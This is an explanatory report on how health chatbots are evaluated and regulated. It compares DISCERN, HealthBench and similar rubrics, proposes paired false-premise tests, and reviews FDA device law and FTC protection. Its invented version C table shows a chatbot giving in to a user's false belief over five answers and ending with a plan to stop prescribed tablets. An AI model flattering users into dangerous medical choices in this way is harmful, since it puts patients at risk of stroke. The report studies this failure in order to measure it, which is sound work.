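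The positive points add up to 25. The agreeable answer earns 5 for plain language and loses 10 for the supplements, so it scores −5 ÷ 25, or −20%. The cautious answer meets every positive criterion except asking for a missing fact, so it scores 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. A reply with the same warnings that also listed supplements as a replacement would score 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. Models often give mixed replies like this, and the lower score would reflect the mix.

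This works because the physician can see the user's message as well as the reply. A criterion can also give points for asking a sensible question to get more context. But the method detects a false premise only if the physician noticed it and wrote a criterion for it. A long list of criteria can also reduce the penalty's effect on the score. If 60 positive points were available, a reply could earn 50 of them for thoroughness, lose 10 for the supplements and still score 67%.

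HealthBench also tests less of a long conversation than it seems to. Under the grading instructions reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the grader scores only the last reply. In version C, the tested model would receive the first four rounds of the argument prewritten, including replies that may not be its own. The score would show how well the model responds to a pushy user at the end, but not whether it would have given in at the second message or whether firmer early replies would have changed what the user said next.

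*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without a clear rationale or any formal link to medical evidence. Its rival test generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. The complaint about weights is fair, since nothing shows that an answer should lose 10 points rather than 6 for offering supplements. But a guideline on high blood pressure describes treatment and is unlikely to cover everything a patient might wrongly believe, so someone still has to read the message and recognise the mistake.

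| Tool | Items | Validation | Context seeking | Premise correction | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 5 items, 5–25 points | 32 professionals on 8 statements; 2 of its developers on 20 answers | No item | Only through the accuracy item | No |
| QAMAI | 6 items, 6–30 points | 27 surgeons on 30 answers | No item | Only through accuracy; the relevance item pulls the other way | No |
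| DISCERN-AI | 7 DISCERN questions, 1–3 points each | Internal consistency on cancer questions | No item | No item | No |
| HealthBench | Separate criteria for each conversation, −10 to +10 points | Several physicians validated 34 consensus criteria | Yes | If a physician wrote a criterion for it | Earlier turns supplied, last reply scored |

### Measuring what a premise does

*Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* combined 11 existing frameworks into a set of 271 questions for evaluating chatbots. But rating one answer on more questions can't show how the answer would have differed if the user had written something else. A paired-prompt test can, because evaluators ask the chatbot the same medical question with and without the false premise.

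The result fits in one number, which can be called premise sensitivity:

premise sensitivity = share of safe answers without the premise − share of safe answers with the premise

A value of zero means the premise did not affect safety, and a positive value means it made the answers less safe. The value can also be negative, for instance if a user's unfounded fear leads the chatbot to recommend a doctor more often.

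Suppose a team puts 100 questions like version A and 100 matching questions like version B to each of two chatbots. These results are invented:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers without the premise | 80% | 98% |
| Safe answers with the premise | 76% | 58% |
| Average | 78% | 78% |
| Premise sensitivity | 4 points | 40 points |

Chatbots X and Y have the same average score, but a study that asked only neutral questions would rate Y 18 points higher. X would score 18 points higher on questions from people who have already decided to stop their tablets, so it would serve them better.

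Premise sensitivity can also mislead if researchers report it alone. A chatbot that gave safe answers 30% of the time in both conditions would have a perfect sensitivity of zero. X is also not necessarily the better product. If one user in ten brings a false premise, Y gives safe answers 94% of the time and X about 80%. Y stays ahead until half of users bring a false premise. Researchers should therefore publish the share of safe answers in each condition and an estimate of how often real users hold the false belief, though that estimate is harder to get.

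The test needs a large sample. With 100 answers in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points for Y's sensitivity and about ±11 for X's. Y clearly has a problem, but X's 4 points could easily be due to chance. The team would need more than 800 answers in each condition to reduce the margin to 4 points. Those answers should cover many different questions, since asking one question 800 times measures only the chatbot's behaviour on that question.

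Each question still needs to be asked several times, because a patient who asks once may get the worst answer and have no way to know it. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench's worst-case scores for models of that time were about a third lower than their averages, and that the models still did not reliably seek context.

The team also has to decide what counts as safe before it sees the answers. In version B, a reasonable rule is that the reply must tell the person not to stop before speaking to a doctor or pharmacist and must not offer supplements as a substitute. If the raters went by general impression instead, a fluent answer might pass for the same reasons it does well on DISCERN.

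Message length also complicates the comparison, because a message with a premise is usually longer than one without. Whittaker and Sun found slightly higher DISCERN scores in studies with longer questions, though length explained only about 4% of the variation. A third version of the message with a harmless extra sentence, such as one saying when the person takes the tablets, would help separate the effect of the belief from the effect of length.

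A chatbot could do well on all of this by ignoring what users say, so the test also needs pairs in which the answer should change. If version B said that the person's doctor had told them to stop the tablets, advising them to continue would be wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tests models on pairs like this, where changing a fact about the patient reverses whether a safety rule applies. Strong models often kept their original judgement. Models can therefore fail by ignoring relevant facts as well as by accepting false ones, and a single measure of how much answers change would not distinguish between these failures.

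Sometimes a user also supplies an article or a test result to support the belief. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the evidence. It pairs medical questions with altered counterparts and tests each with and without evidence. It also tests prompts that tell the model to be sceptical. Researchers could separate the two effects in version B by adding a real or invented article about supplements to half the messages.

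### Rating whole conversations

Version C has to be rated as a whole conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes this argument about mental health, where risk can build up gradually. It cites research in which chatbots' displays of empathy and talk of a relationship with the user usually first appeared after the second turn and then increased. Grading only the last reply could miss where things went wrong. Similarly, in an argument about tablets, a chatbot that gives in at the second message and corrects itself at the fifth may get a good final grade, although the person may have thrown the tablets away in between.

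Some newer rubrics cover the whole exchange. With one in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the rater judges the pattern across all replies and gives extra weight to failures to provide critical information. This rubric measures conversational quality, meaning clarity, length and tone, so it could miss a politely worded mistake. Conversations too short to assess get a default score of 4 out of 5.

Patients can also do the rating. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of the Patient–Artificial Intelligence Rating Instrument* (Rodman, Lowe and colleagues, 2026), adults rated their own past health conversations on 12 items about communication and engagement, plus a separate item on harm. Patients know what they left out and how the advice affected them, which outside raters can't see. But a patient who still believes the tablets were the problem will probably rate the agreeable chatbot highly,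 and may not connect a later stroke with the conversation.

Researchers must also choose whether to challenge the chatbot with a fixed script or a simulated patient. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same five messages, but the third may make no sense if the chatbot has already addressed its objection. A simulated patient can respond to what the chatbot wrote, but then each chatbot faces a slightly different argument. Either way, the test needs a comparison conversation of equal length without the false belief. Manoranjan and colleagues found that models that did not adopt the patient's belief sometimes still changed their diagnosis. Without a comparison, researchers could not tell how many of these changes would have happened in any long conversation.

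### Letting a model do the scoring

Paired prompts, repeats and long conversations produce thousands of answers, too many for two clinicians to read, so researchers may want a language model to rate them. Blackman et al. tested whether GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3 could apply DISCERN. They searched for studies since 2019 that gave exact web addresses and human DISCERN scores, and retrieved archived copies of 42 pages. Each model scored the pages under four kinds of prompt, ranging from a bare request to one that asked DISCERN's questions separately and included its guidance.

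Agreement with the human scores was weak to moderate. The most detailed prompt helped a little, mainly for o3, which did better than the newer GPT-5.2. All three models rated good pages too low and poor pages too high, so anyone who used them to screen out bad information would let some of it through.

The models' scores also varied between runs. When they scored nine pages ten times each, the gap between a page's highest and lowest scores averaged 17.5 points and reached 43. The "fair" and "good" bands are each 12 points wide, so the typical page could change category from one run to the next. Averaging the ten runs didn't bring the scores closer to the human ones. This makes sense if much of the error is the pull towards the middle, because averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias.

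Human scores are an imperfect standard because DISCERN raters often disagree, and Blackman et al. say the compression is expected when predicting such noisy, subjective scores. But human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, a study of diabetes information, three people's DISCERN scores for websites correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, while ChatGPT's scores differed notably from theirs.

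A better model may well close this gap, but close agreement with human raters would not make the scores valid. If careful people give the agreeable answer 77 out of 80, an automatic rater that matches them perfectly gives it 77 too. High agreement would show that a machine can replace people at applying DISCERN, but not that DISCERN measures safety or that the answer was right for the person who asked. Using a language model as the rater also adds a risk, because a model that tends to accept users' premises may give a high score to an answer that accepted a false one. If the same model wrote and graded the answer, it could make both errors.

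Automatic grading is better suited to narrower tasks. Deciding whether a reply tells someone to keep taking their tablets requires much less judgement than scoring its balance from 1 to 5, and a person can check a sample quickly. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, people checked 70 samples of Claude's work on the study and found 93% of them accurate.

Errors at that rate are tolerable if they are equally common in both conditions. If a grader labelled 7% of safe answers as unsafe and 7% of unsafe answers as safe, every measured difference would shrink by 14%. Chatbot Y's sensitivity would appear as about 34 points instead of 40, which would not change the conclusion. A grader that makes more mistakes when the premise is present is a bigger problem, so the human check should cover each condition separately.

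### What the old instruments still measure

DISCERN is still useful for evaluating chatbots. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, five chatbots scored well for relevance and for acknowledging several treatments, but worse for addressing uncertainty and what happens without treatment. Those gaps matter to a man deciding whether to have surgery, and a test that counted only false statements or accepted premises would have missed them. Researchers can also use the same questions to compare chatbots with the leaflets and websites that patients would otherwise read.

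Patients can also use the DISCERN questions themselves. Someone who has just read the agreeable answer might pause at question 12, on what happens without treatment, or question 15, on what to discuss with a doctor. The answer would still earn its points, but the questions might lead the person to ask the chatbot or a pharmacist about the tablets. No direct evidence shows that this works with chatbot users, though Charnock had a similar use in mind when she described DISCERN as a way to raise issues for discussion.

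The instruments are most defensible when their assumptions roughly hold, as with a general question that assumes no particular belief, such as "What are the treatments for prostate cancer?" Even then, researchers need to be clear about the score's limits. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* does this well, stating that scoring single chatbot answers adapts DISCERN from its normal use and that nobody separately checked the answers for errors, omissions or harmful advice.

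*A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* offers a workable way to divide the assessment. Its first phase scored answers to standard questions with DISCERN-AI, the Global Quality Score and similar tools. For conversations with users, four gastroenterologists used a separate rubric to judge how well the chatbot gathered information, whether it waited long enough before reaching a judgement, and whether its recommendation was accurate and safe. A chatbot that recommended supplements before asking which tablets the person took would lose points on that rubric for its timing alone.

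## When does US federal law treat health software as a medical device?

People use quality instruments to rate an answer after a chatbot has written it. Medical device law can apply earlier, because the government can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. Whether that law applies to health software in practice depends first on what the maker intends the software for, then on whether Congress has excluded that type of software, and finally on whether the FDA chooses to enforce the rules.

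### The device definition and intended use

The U.S. Code defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing a disease or other condition, for curing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body are generally drugs. The definition depends on a product's intended use, not on how well it works or how dangerous it is. A thermometer sold for detecting fever is a device even if it always shows the same temperature. A chainsaw is dangerous, but it is not a device because it isn't intended for any of these uses.

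The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) lists duties that come with device status, including registering the product, notifying the agency before marketing it, and following rules on labelling, manufacturing and reporting harm. The FDA asks for more evidence about riskier devices and exempts many low-risk ones from review before sale.

The definition depends on intention, which eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) describes as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their statements and advertising, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. It can also include their knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose they never advertised.

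A company therefore can't escape the definition just by denying a medical purpose. When the FDA revised this rule in 2021, it cited many court cases to support its position in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. In one case, a seller had labelled products as incense and "not for drug use", but the court found from the overall circumstances that they were drugs, sold as substitutes for cocaine. In another, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, and the court reasoned that buyers could tell what they needed to know from the setting. A seller's claims can also make a harmless product legally a drug, as happened when one seller promoted honey as a cure for various diseases.

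### What Congress excluded

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five types of software function from the device definition. Three cover the administration of health facilities, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of test results. The other two matter more for chatbots. One is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The other is some clinical decision support (CDS) software. CDS software supports decisions about diagnosis, treatment or prevention, usually by giving recommendations for a particular patient.

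In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency divides the CDS exclusion into four criteria. A software function must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
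3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern and fails the first criterion. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

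The other criteria concern who uses the software and whether they can check its reasoning. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and whether any expected patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning.

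A doctor whose program recommends a drug for high blood pressure can compare the recommendation with a guideline and with what they know about the patient. Patients usually can't make that check, and on paper the law protects them more, because Congress wrote the exclusion only for recommendations to a "health care professional". The FDA states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full document, gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The program fails the third criterion because the user is not a professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

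But software does not become a device merely by failing these criteria. A recipe app fails the third criterion because it gives no recommendations to health professionals, but it has no medical purpose, so it isn't a device. The FDA's statement about patients makes sense only for software intended to help them prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is intended for that is disputed.

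Congress also told the FDA to regulate products function by function. Under the U.S. Code, if a product has one function that is a device and another that is not, the FDA may regulate only the device function, although it may consider how the other function affects it. This works well for a fitness watch that also analyses heart rhythms, because an engineer can identify the part that does each job. A chatbot's functions are much harder to separate, because it uses the same model and text box to plan a holiday and to explain a rash.

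### The two guidances of January 6, 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) and general wellness products. Guidance describes how the agency interprets the law and does not bind anyone. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also call it unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

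The main change for CDS concerns software that gives a professional a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated such software as a device because it did not offer a list of options. When only one treatment made sense, developers therefore seemed to need to add unsuitable alternatives. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it will not enforce requirements that legally apply. For example, a program may suggest a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

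The limits of this policy are unclear. It can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not say where the cutoff is between those periods. They also observe that the FDA could have decided that single recommendations meet the third criterion. It chose enforcement discretion instead, which it can withdraw later.

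The FDA also relaxed its view of what counts as medical information and asked for less detailed explanations of algorithms. It moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which made little practical difference because software must meet both. On January 29, it reissued the document to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions.

These changes neither help nor restrict software for patients. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA announced no new or clearer policy for health chatbots, symptom checkers or other decision support for consumers. In a paragraph about software for patients and caregivers, the FDA calls it a device, says the agency supports wider access to such software, and refers developers to existing policies. Developers can tell from this that a product may be a device, but not whether the FDA will treat it as one.

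The FDA's first draft guidance, from 2017, covered "patient decision support" alongside clinical decision support. The agency proposed not to enforce device requirements for low-risk software if patients could review the basis of its recommendations themselves. A second draft, in 2019, limited this policy to software that informed decisions about non-serious conditions. As Covington notes, the final 2022 guidance contained no such policy, and the 2026 revision did not restore it.

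The drafts would have set a test for consumer software similar to the one for software used by professionals. They relied on patients being able to judge the reasons for a recommendation, which is doubtful when one of those reasons is the patient's mistaken belief. Someone who wrongly thinks their tablets are causing dizziness would probably find an explanation that starts from that belief convincing.

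### General wellness products

The other guidance covers low-risk products for general wellness, for which the FDA allows two kinds of claim. A company can promote things such as sleep, fitness or weight management without mentioning disease, or it can link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease if the link is well accepted. One of the FDA's examples is a product that promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

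The FDA kept this definition but relaxed its position on sensors. In a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable device estimated blood pressure, it had argued that such estimates were "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive sensor can estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not guide medical treatment, and if its numbers resemble clinical values, the maker must have validated them.

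Gonzalez and Newberger write that this "guts" the warning letter. However, Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) argues that the FDA is still strict about products like WHOOP's, citing the company's colour-coded target zones and "medical-grade" marketing. The two views are compatible because the FDA has dropped the idea that a blood pressure estimate is always medical, but can still object to how a company presents one.

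A wellness product becomes ineligible if its advertising, interface or functions include treatment guidance, diagnostic thresholds or prompts for specific clinical action. The FDA's list of disqualifying features also includes "references to specific diseases", although its own examples of acceptable claims mention high blood pressure and diabetes. The list follows a passage about sensors, so the FDA may have meant it to apply only to them, but it didn't state that limit.

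Under the rules on notifications, a wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional, but it may not call a reading abnormal or name a possible disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who would be told to get help without being told why. A chatbot that followed these rules strictly would have to leave out the explanation that might persuade a reluctant patient to go.

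### How general-purpose chatbots stay outside

Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots mainly rely on not claiming a medical purpose. They can describe a chatbot as a source of general information on any subject, like an encyclopedia, and add that it does not replace a doctor. OpenAI used such a disclaimer even for ChatGPT Health. These statements are evidence of what the company intends, but they don't settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. They are more believable for a product with thousands of uses than they were for the cocaine substitute.

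Many health questions also fall under the wellness rules. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law excludes software intended only to support a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, while other wellness products depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion. A chatbot function that only suggests exercises or plans healthier meals is therefore not a device, and the FDA could not make it one by changing its guidance.

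The FDA uses enforcement discretion for some software that meets the definition of a device. According to Innolitics' *2019 FDA Guidance*, a transcript of the agency's policy on device software and mobile apps, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain lower-risk functions. These include some symptom checkers, which match a list of symptoms to possible conditions and advise on when to see a doctor. Such programs still meet the definition, and the policy doesn't make them safe. The FDA is choosing to spend its time elsewhere and could change the policy without an act of Congress.

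The FDA wrote that policy for programs that work through a checklist. A chatbot can start with a checklist and then discuss which medicine to take, which resembles the patient decision support that the FDA calls a device. Covington reported that the agency planned to revise the policy in fiscal year 2026 and might clarify this boundary.

### Should known use count towards intended use?

Critics of this arrangement can argue that companies know how people use their chatbots. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health, and it has publicised the story of Ayrin Santoso, whose mother went to hospital after a warning from ChatGPT. A company that publicises such stories is arguably promoting a use that it disclaims.

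The eCFR rule supports this argument because it explicitly allows knowledge of an unadvertised use as evidence of intended use. Under an exception, a device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers are using it in an unapproved way. But that exception applies to devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. It does not mention consumers, or products that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted. The Federal Register also cites a 1976 congressional report in which lawmakers wrote that the government may consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device.

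RAPS's *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule* reports that the FDA, while preparing the 2021 rule, rejected industry's argument that only promotional claims should count in deciding a product's intended use. The FDA objects that a claims-only rule would let sellers avoid regulation by making no claims. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting Supreme Court justices agreed with the FDA that other evidence can count, noting that the law uses the word "intended" and not "claimed", but the majority left the question open.

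A better reply is that a maker's knowledge of how people use its product is only one piece of evidence about what the maker intends. Search companies know that people look up symptoms, and libraries know that people borrow medical books. If that knowledge were enough, the books would be medical devices. The court in the laughing gas case accepted that buyers' intentions could be relevant, but only as evidence of what the sellers intended. The balloons had one obvious use at a rock concert, whereas most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with health.

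This reply is convincing for a chatbot that answers health questions among many others. It is weaker for features that a company builds specifically for health, because the rule also treats a product's design as evidence of its intended use. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) warned makers of consumer products about this a year before ChatGPT appeared. A feature that connects a chatbot to a person's medical records, for example, has little purpose except to help answer questions about their health. The exclusion for electronic records might not protect such a feature, because Congress did not extend it to software intended to analyse records for diagnosis or treatment.

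Consultants at Innolitics similarly expect a disclaimer to make little difference if a chatbot regularly gives advice on managing disease, and they recommend that developers block answers about diagnosis and medication doses. Innolitics sells regulatory services, so it has a commercial reason to encourage caution. Blocking those answers would also deprive users of the good ones, and Santoso might have received only a suggestion to see a professional.

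### Classifying the blood pressure questions

Suppose the person with the blood pressure tablets sends version A, the open question about dizziness, and version B, the request for supplements, to the same general-purpose chatbot. The law classifies software functions, not individual messages, so each version in the table represents something the chatbot does regularly.

| Step | Version A: causes of dizziness | Version B: supplements instead of tablets |
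|---|---|---|
| Is there a medical purpose? | Uncertain; suggesting causes can be general information or diagnosis | Uncertain; choosing a replacement for a prescription looks like treatment |
| Does the healthy lifestyle exclusion apply? | Probably not, because the question is about a symptom and a medicine | No, because the supplements are meant to treat high blood pressure |
| Does it meet CDS criteria 1 and 2? | Yes, the input is typed medical information | Yes, for the same reason |
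| Does it meet CDS criteria 3 and 4? | No, the user is a patient | No, the user is a patient |
| Could enforcement discretion apply? | Possibly, as for a symptom checker | Unlikely under the existing examples |

The outcome depends mostly on the first step. If the FDA accepts that the company intends only to provide general information, neither function is a device and the remaining steps don't matter. If it finds a medical purpose, both are probably devices, but the company could reasonably argue for enforcement discretion in version A by comparing the answer to a symptom checker's list of possible causes. Version B is harder to defend this way because its answer names supplements and explains how to use them, which helps the person carry out a treatment decision.

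The distinction between the versions is still not firm. A chatbot might answer version A by saying that the tablets are the most likely cause and a lower dose often helps, which is close to treatment advice. It might answer version B with general facts about magnesium. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers how strongly an output steers its reader, but the January guidances don't give developers a way to measure this for patients.

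The safety of the answer has little effect on how the software is classified. A cautious reply to version B would tell the person to keep taking the tablets, call a doctor and ask about a lower dose. That is good advice, but it is specific guidance about treatment, so it fits the wellness policy no better than the dangerous reply does. A company that wanted to avoid looking like a device maker might prefer a vague reply over both.

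The analysis would change if the user were a pharmacist. Software designed for professionals could meet the third criterion if it responded to a pharmacist's description of the same patient by recommending a blood pressure check before a dose change. It would also have to show the basis for its recommendation and leave the pharmacist time to review it. The FDA could then leave the software unregulated, even if identical advice would make a patient's version a device.

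### Federal protection without device status

When health software is not a medical device, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) provides the main federal protection for its users. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Companies must have sound scientific evidence for health claims before making them, and the FTC's 2022 guidance on health products applies this requirement to apps.

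The FTC used this power in 2016 against Aura Labs, which sold a phone app called Instant Blood Pressure. The company had claimed that the app measured blood pressure as accurately as a cuff, but the FTC alleged that its readings were significantly less accurate. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without scientific evidence. It also included a judgment of nearly $600,000, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay.

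A chatbot company could face a similar case if it advertised safe, personalised advice about medicines and its chatbot regularly helped people replace their tablets with supplements. A small-print disclaimer would not necessarily protect it, since the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives. The FTC would have much weaker grounds for a case against a company that consistently promises only general information, and describing the product that way also helps the company under device law.

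The FTC can also act against an unfair practice without proving that anyone made a false claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Training that makes a chatbot agree with dangerous beliefs might qualify. The company would probably reply that users could have called a pharmacist and that many others got useful answers. The FTC would then need evidence of how often the chatbot gives harmful advice, but it has no general power to make companies collect that evidence before they release a product.

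The Consumer Product Safety Commission is a less likely source of protection. The FDA explains in a footnote to its wellness guidance that devices are generally outside the commission's authority over consumer products, so a product that is not a device could in principle fall within it. But the commission mostly deals with physical goods such as toys and heaters, and its rules are poorly suited to a conversation about blood pressure tablets.

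## Does the line hold when a conversation moves from information to advice?

A conversation can begin with a general question about dizziness and end with instructions for replacing a prescription. Under US law, whether a software function is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so its status does not change when a conversation moves from an explanation to a treatment plan. The FDA considers this problem in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, released on August 18, 2026.

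### What the FDA published

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asks for public views on assessing risk, testing devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. It is not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose any policy change or tell companies what evidence they will need. The paper also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what it describes.

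The FDA also does not specify which products it has in mind. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 30-page paper offers no test for whether a function is a device. The agency acknowledges that "some or all" of the current uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its device oversight. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could therefore conclude that nothing in the paper applies to it.

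Firmer rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years later.

The new paper follows two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. At the first, in November 2024, FDA official Aldo Badano listed the scientific problems that generative AI creates for regulators. One was how to define a product's intended use when its inputs and outputs are open-ended, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

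The second meeting, on November 6, 2025, dealt with mental health products, including chatbots that offer therapy. In its briefing for that meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA wrote that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health. Most mental health apps were wellness products that it had never reviewed, and it acknowledged that users may not know the difference.

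### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests placing each AI function on two axes. One axis describes what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

- non-directive information, such as a score for a person's risk of future heart trouble
- action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
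- action under a professional's supervision, such as starting a set of treatment orders that a doctor oversees
- fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a medicine with no professional involved

The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital, or someone with diabetes on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that take action, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

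*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this scheme to the international standard for managing device risk, which is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The more independently software acts, the less oversight there is, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

The patient is usually the only person who can catch a consumer chatbot's error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether this makes functions for patients riskier. The agency links the question to the Cures Act criterion that a professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation. A patient who starts from a false premise is even less able to make that check.

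### How information becomes more directive

Directiveness is how strongly an output steers its reader toward a particular action. The FDA suggests that it may be a continuum, which fits chatbots better than a choice between "information" and "advice". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

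"Magnesium lowers blood pressure slightly in some trials" is general information. "People in your position often start with 300 mg of magnesium at dinner" contains no instruction, but someone who has asked what to take instead of their tablets will probably treat it as one. A company that trained its chatbot to write only sentences like the second would have changed little about the advice except its grammar.

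Personal answers also make chatbots useful. An answer that accounts for someone's kidney disease is more directive than a list of common painkillers, and usually safer. The FDA's scheme implies that a company whose product gives directive answers needs better evidence that they are right, but it does not treat such answers as bad.

The FDA similarly holds that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that directs action may not make the answer less directive. This seems correct for a supplement plan that ends with those words, since the person can follow the plan tonight and mention it to the doctor next month. But a referral can itself be directive and still be the right advice, as when a chatbot tells someone to ring a pharmacist before missing a dose.

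### Version C, answer by answer

The FDA is considering whether to assess conversational devices over realistic conversations, because a chatbot may start by giving information and gradually move towards telling the person what to do. Version C of the blood pressure example is a conversation of this kind, in which the person asks for supplements to replace their tablets, then defends the plan in four more messages.

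The table describes five invented answers from a chatbot that gradually gives in.

| Answer | What it tells the person | Position on the activity axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep taking the tablets and ring a pharmacist today about the dizziness | Action-directing |
| 2 | The timing suggests a side effect, and doctors can often lower the dose | Mostly non-directive |
| 3 | Some people manage without tablets, and magnesium and beetroot juice lower blood pressure slightly in some trials | Non-directive in wording, more directive in context |
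| 4 | The tablets clearly do not suit this person, so magnesium is a better choice, at a stated dose; talk to your doctor | Action-directing, despite the disclaimer |
| 5 | A plan for the five weeks until the next appointment: stop the tablets tonight, take magnesium at dinner, and check blood pressure on Sundays | Strongly action-directing |

The first and last answers are both action-directing, but the first protects the person and the last endangers them. Directiveness measures how strongly an answer urges action, not whether the action is right. A company that made its chatbot less directive to reduce regulatory risk might weaken the first answer, which is the best of the five.

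The chatbot makes its most important concession in the third answer, where it stops warning the person and starts listing replacements. Every statement in that answer could be accurate. Software that flagged only answers that tell the person what to do might miss it and flag the fourth instead, after the chatbot has already accepted both the cause and the decision.

The second axis helps more. A wrong answer about blood pressure tablets could contribute to a stroke, so the function would rank high for consequences however a particular reply was worded. If the FDA also judged the function by where its conversations realistically lead, the company would have to show that the chatbot rarely reaches the fourth and fifth answers, not just point to the third.

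In each of these examples, the chatbot only gives an answer. If it could also order the magnesium and cancel the repeat prescription, it would move to the far end of the axis, because no professional is supervising. The FDA asks separately whether such agentic systems, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, need additional oversight.

Longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. If it had an independent 5% chance of giving in at each message, it would give in at least once in about 23% of five-message conversations (1 − 0.95⁵). The real figure may well be lower, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes of diagnosis came after the first objection. Still, a one-message test would miss part of the risk.

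### Would a competency test include false premises?

Testing every possible conversation is impossible, so the FDA looks to medical training for an alternative. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and face further assessment later, rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. The agency is considering two similar stages for devices, which it calls benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Companies would test the finished product, including its settings and safeguards, not just the language model inside it.

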